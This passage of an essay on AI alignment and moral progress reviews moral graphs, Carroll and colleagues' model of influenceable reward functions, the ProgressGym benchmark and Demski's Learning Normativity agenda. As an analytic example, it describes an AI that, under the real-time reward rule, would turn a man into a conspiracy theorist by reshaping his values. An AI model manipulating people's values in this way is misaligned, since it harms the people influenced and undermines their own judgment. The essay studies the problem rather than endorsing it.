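Klingefjord and colleagues prefer their graph to coherent extrapolated volition because people can inspect it and trace each value back to those who contributed it, which is a considerable practical advantage. But interviewing people, showing them stories and asking for their verdicts is itself a reflection procedure, and someone could write its rules in advance. They concede that the method may do poorly in situations where no human has become wise. They hope a superintelligent AI could add new arrows for people to check, which would make the graph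 more like an extrapolation, but the planter would then have to check an arrow to values he finds absurd.

### A course that changes the person who takes it

A moral graph relies on people's opinions about a change in values. *AI Alignment with Changing and Influenceable Reward Functions* (Carroll, Foote and colleagues, 2024) models how the change happens. In a standard model of decision-making, an AI chooses actions to get the highest total from one fixed *reward function*, a rule that scores what happens. In the paper's model, a person's reward function depends on their state of mind, which the AI's actions can change.

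For example, an AI assistant can enrol a woman in a course. The course is worth −1 by her present values, but it would give her new values by which it is worth +3. If the assistant does nothing, her values stay as they are and the result is worth 0 by either standard. Neither choice is best by both sets of values, so Carroll and colleagues call such a case *normatively ambiguous*.

They compare eight rules that could settle it. With these numbers, the rules give the following answers:

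| Rule | Whose values count | Enrol her? |
|---|---|---|
| Real-time reward | Hers at each moment | No |
| Final reward | Hers at the end | Yes |
| Initial reward | Hers at the start | No |
| Natural shifts reward | Those she would have had without the AI | No |
| Constrained real-time reward | Hers at each moment, but the AI mustn't change how they would have developed | No |
| Myopic reward | Hers now, looking one step ahead | No |
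| Privileged reward | Those the designer considers correct | Depends on the designer |
| ParetoUD | All those she could come to have, each of which must find the result at least as good as inaction | No |

Small changes can reverse these answers. If she could take a second course worth the same amounts, the real-time rule would add −1 for the first and +3 for the second, for a total of +2, so under that rule the assistant should enrol her in both. Carroll and colleagues give a more worrying example of this pattern, in which an AI can turn a man called Bob into a conspiracy theorist. The first step is worth −100 by Bob's original values, but each further step is worth +100 by his new ones. If the AI looks at least three steps ahead, then under the real-time rule it should convert him.

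We can't tell from the numbers which changes are improvements. Whether the woman's course is a year with abolitionists or a year's training for overseers, it could be worth −1 before and +3 afterwards. Carroll and colleagues observe that people may change their minds about whether the influence is desirable if they hear a different story about the same mathematics. They conclude that the formal structure alone may not be enough to identify the right rule.

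Carroll and colleagues' model therefore makes the conflict clear, but settling it takes a further judgment, which a reflection procedure could supply. They list one such procedure, coherent extrapolated volition, as an example of the privileged-reward rule, which works well if the designer has chosen the right values.

Even the right values wouldn't remove every difficulty. In another of their examples, adapted from the philosopher Derek Parfit, a man called Derek wants above all to be a poet but would hate being one. An AI that helps him become a poet will therefore give him values that oppose his original ambition. Similarly, an AI that acted on someone's ideal values might move the person's actual values further from those ideals.

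The ParetoUD rule looks safest because it allows the AI to influence people only when the result is acceptable under every set of values they could have. But if the planter's present values count, the rule can rule out abolition. Carroll and colleagues acknowledge that inaction may often be the only choice that satisfies it. They think all eight rules risk either harmful influence or excessive caution, though they are hopeful that AI systems could still help people acceptably, as people help one another without a theory of changing selves.

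In one respect, Carroll and colleagues' model can express less than reflection can. Its reward functions score actions and situations, but they can't directly score a change from one set of values to another. A planter who wishes he were less cruel can't state that wish in the model, whereas Yudkowsky's procedure explicitly uses people's wishes about who they want to be. Carroll and colleagues list this as a limitation. They also consider only states of mind that a person could actually reach, which may exclude ideal observers and extrapolated selves.

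### Nine centuries of changing values

An AI might learn from history what counts as an improvement. In *ProgressGym*, Qiu, Zhang and colleagues (2024) worry that AI systems trained on present-day preferences will reinforce present-day moral mistakes. They want these systems to learn from how values have changed, so they built a set of tests from 38 gigabytes of text written between 1221 and 2022.

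Qiu and colleagues trained a large and a small language model on the writing of each of the nine centuries, making 18 models that stand in for people from the past. They describe each model's values with 19 numbers, which they calculate from its answers to 5,104 questions. Some questions are moral dilemmas, and others are about general outlook.

An AI system then has three tasks. The first is to keep up with people's values as they change from century to century. The second is to match the values of later centuries before seeing them. In the third, the AI and the simulated people learn from each other, and the score depends on whether those people keep pace with real history.

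The last two tasks need a measure of progress, and Qiu and colleagues use closeness to the values of later centuries. Roughly, for each century, they take an AI's best match with that century or any later one, and add up the results. Suppose there were only three centuries:

| AI system | Match with 18th century | Match with 19th | Match with 20th | Score |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Old-fashioned | 1.0 | 0.6 | 0.2 | 1.0 + 0.6 + 0.2 = 1.8 |
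| Modern | 0.2 | 0.6 | 1.0 | 1.0 + 1.0 + 1.0 = 3.0 |

If history had happened in reverse, the old-fashioned system would have scored 3.0. Qiu and colleagues say they deliberately assume nothing about the direction of moral progress, so their score treats whichever values came later as progress. That is reasonable if the aim is to predict values, but random drift would also count as progress. In 1803, a score based on the latest French values would have counted Napoleon's restoration of slavery as progress.

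Qiu and colleagues compare AI systems that retrain on each century's preferences with systems that extrapolate from earlier centuries to predict the next ones. The table gives the best scores with direct preference optimisation, a method that trains a model on pairs of better and worse answers. Higher scores are better, but scores can't be compared across tasks.

| Task | Retrain each century | First-order extrapolation | Second-order extrapolation |
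|---|---|---|---|
| Follow | 7.03 | 6.95 | 6.68 |
| Predict | 31.68 | 31.33 | 30.07 |
| Influence in both directions | 36.65 | 36.54 | 38.96 |

Extrapolation did slightly worse on the first two tasks, including the prediction task, but the second-order version did best on the third. With reinforcement learning from human feedback as the training method instead, second-order extrapolation did best on the first two tasks but broke the model on the third. Qiu and colleagues call the results exploratory and far from conclusive.

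Another limit of the data is that almost all the documents are in English. The tests also suggest that the historical models reflect past values only to a limited extent, likely in part because Qiu and colleagues built them by retraining Llama 3, which had already learned from modern text. The sources are mostly books, newspapers, scholarly articles and legal documents, so a model of the eighteenth century probably draws far more on people like the planter than on the people he owned.

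ProgressGym describes changes that actually happened, including any that came from war or fashion without any argument, so in that sense it covers more than reflection does. But deliberators could also arrive at the values of 2022, so the model doesn't describe values that reflection can't reach. It also can't represent people in 2022 as wrong, except by predicting that later people will disagree with them. Qiu and colleagues suggest another promising route, having AI systems help with moral philosophy.

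### Correction at every level

Critics also want a model in which people can revise the standard of improvement itself. The AI researcher Abram Demski comes closest to such a model in *Learning Normativity*, a research agenda from 2020. He begins with how children learn language. They hear plenty of mistakes, and no teacher or grammar book is right every time, yet nearly all learn to speak well. They can also recognise correct usage better than they can produce it, which helps them correct themselves.

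Demski wants AI systems to learn good conduct in a similar way, without treating any source as perfectly reliable. People can be wrong about what is good, about how to learn what is good, about how to judge a way of learning, and so on without end. He doesn't expect anyone to write down, at any level, a measure of success that a system could safely maximise. He therefore wants people to be able to correct the system at every level, including the part that handles their corrections.

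He also wants the system to be able to reinterpret old feedback when it learns, for example, that a person's judgments get worse just before lunch, or that "weird" sometimes means "unusual" and sometimes "bad". Suppose the planter's tutors taught him that a gentleman protects his dependants. If he later stops thinking of the workers as dependants, he should be able to keep what he learned about protecting people.

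Demski tests these ideas on a design built from *quantilizers*, which rely only partly on their own scoring rules. For example, a quantilizer might take 100 plans that people would ordinarily make, score them, and choose at random from the best ten. It would have at most a one in ten chance of choosing any one plan, including a terrible plan that scores highly.

In Demski's design, the system also learns the scoring rule, the pool of ordinary plans and the size of the top group. It combines a plan with all three in a package. It then uses the scoring rule from one package, the pool from a second and the group size from a third to choose a new package. It repeats this until the mix of packages stops changing. People can give feedback on any part of the process, and the system uses it to revise its beliefs about which mix it should have started with.

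A mix that has stopped changing isn't necessarily good, and Demski expects that many of the possible resting points would be crazy. A much simpler rule than his shows how the starting point can decide the result. Suppose each package either condemns or defends slavery, and each new package adopts the majority view of three packages drawn at random. If a share *p* of the packages condemns slavery, the next share is

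3*p*² − 2*p*³.

If 60% condemn slavery at the start, the share rises over five rounds to 65%, 72%, 80%, 90% and then 97%. If 40% condemn it at the start, the share falls to 3% after five rounds. In both cases the packages end up almost unanimous, and neither group finds much left to correct.

Demski says his design does badly at reinterpreting feedback, because someone has to decide how each correction changes the system, and that decision is then permanent. He also suspects that the starting mix is a top level that people can't properly correct. Harmful packages in that mix could select successors that look harmless but have subtle flaws, then disappear, leaving nothing to show where the flaws came from. He sees a way around this in theory but doesn't know how to carry it out.

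Jérémy, who reviewed the agenda in 2021 with Adam Shimi and Joe Collman, notes that a process that examines itself would depend heavily on its starting assumptions, and that different processes could reach different conclusions. The reviewers also question the comparison with language. English has no single correct usage, because good journalism and good fiction follow different norms. If morality is like that, someone could keep getting better at following planters' norms without getting closer to rejecting slavery.

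Demski has continued the project in *Pointing at Normativity*, a series of ten essays. His goal of correction at every level addresses a real weakness in procedures whose rules nobody can revise. But reflection procedures can also allow their own rules to be revised. In the discussion of the 2020 agenda, Demski mentions that a system trained to imitate HCH could learn to answer questions about human values, about how to learn them, and about how to answer those questions. Yudkowsky's extrapolation can also replace itself. If Demski's design worked, it would be another process that someone fixed in advance, even though it could later revise nearly everything about itself.

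### What a richer model would have to prove

| Model | What represents values | How they change | What marks a change as better | Could deliberators return the same values? |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Moral graph | Lists of what people attend to when choosing | People learn a wiser value | The judgment of most participants | Yes, since the interviews and votes are already a procedure |
| Changing reward functions | A scoring rule for each state of mind | Actions change the person's state of mind | A further rule that the designer chooses | Yes, if they can describe the scoring rule |
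| ProgressGym | 19 numbers | One century follows another | Closeness to later centuries | Yes, though they might prefer other values |
| Learning normativity | Scoring rules that people can correct | Feedback at any level | People's feedback and the starting mix | Yes, if they can also revise their own methods |

None of these models expresses an improvement that reflection couldn't also produce, but they do describe how someone gets from one set of values to the next, which most reflection procedures barely describe. A moral graph shows who judged a change wise. Carroll and colleagues' model shows when the case for a change depends on values that the change itself would create. Both would help a planter's critics find the step where he went wrong, if they already had some idea of what counts as wrong.

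The models don't establish the capture claim either. To do that, a model would have to reliably lead people to improvements, but each takes its verdicts from a source that has been wrong before. Most participants, people in later centuries and people giving feedback have all favoured slavery at some time. Each model also starts with a format for values, so awareness growth remains a problem when a new idea doesn't fit that format.

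A critic could still defeat the capture claim by proving that every fixed procedure misses some improvement, even if each one misses a different improvement. In 1931 the logician Kurt Gödel proved something of this form about arithmetic. For any consistent set of axioms that is strong enough for basic arithmetic and that a computer program could list, some true statement about numbers doesn't follow from the axioms. If that statement is added as a new axiom, there will be another true statement that doesn't follow from the expanded set.

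If moral improvements were like truths of arithmetic, people could repair a reflection procedure forever and never finish. A moral realist might find this plausible. To prove it, though, a critic would need to define what makes one set of values better than another as precisely as Gödel could define what makes a statement about numbers true, and none of these models provides such a definition.
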